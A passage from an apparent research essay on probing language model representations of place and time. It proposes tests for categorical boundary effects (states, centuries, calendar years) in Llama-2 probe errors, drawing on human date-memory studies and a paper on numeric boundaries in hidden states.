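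A single pair is weak evidence when the typical error is several degrees. A stronger test would take all pairs of US cities whose order contradicts the order of their states, and match each with an equally distant pair whose order agrees with that of their states. A blurred continuous map would reverse both kinds of pair equally often, whereas a map that also reflects state membership would reverse the contradictory pairs more often. Nobody appears to have run this test on probe predictions, although the US list would support it.

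### Calendar boundaries in remembered dates

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Prohaska (1988) found that calendar boundaries affect the errors people make when remembering dates. Such errors would arise if people reliably remembered which period an event fell in but only roughly remembered where in that period it fell. They would then misdate events near the edge of a period only inwards, placing those at the start too late and those at the end too early.

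To look for this in a probe, the researcher plots the average signed error against years since the century began. If the representation encodes only the century, the probe dates deaths at the start of a century about 50 years too late and deaths at the end about 50 years too early. The errors then form a sawtooth, which a continuous timeline wouldn't produce. Llama-2-7B's equal slopes for dates suggest little or no sawtooth, but a within-century correlation of 0.12 makes that estimate rough.

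News headlines are better suited to the test. Llama-2-70B's R² of 0.746 on eleven years of headlines implies a typical error of about 1.6 years, and each year has more than 2,000 headlines. Plotting the average error by month would show whether the probe dates January headlines too late and December headlines too early. None of the studies described here reports such a plot, for headlines or for historical figures.

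The nearest published result is about numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured distances between activations for numbers on either side of 10 and 100, where the digit count changes. Crossing such a boundary explained 5% to 27% of the variation in distance beyond what logarithmic compression explains. In most of the models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, the distances were warped even though the models' answers didn't reliably identify which side of the boundary a number was on. The paper attributes the effect to how the numbers are written. Undated headlines and people's names don't contain the date, so a jump at New Year for these inputs couldn't come from the digits.
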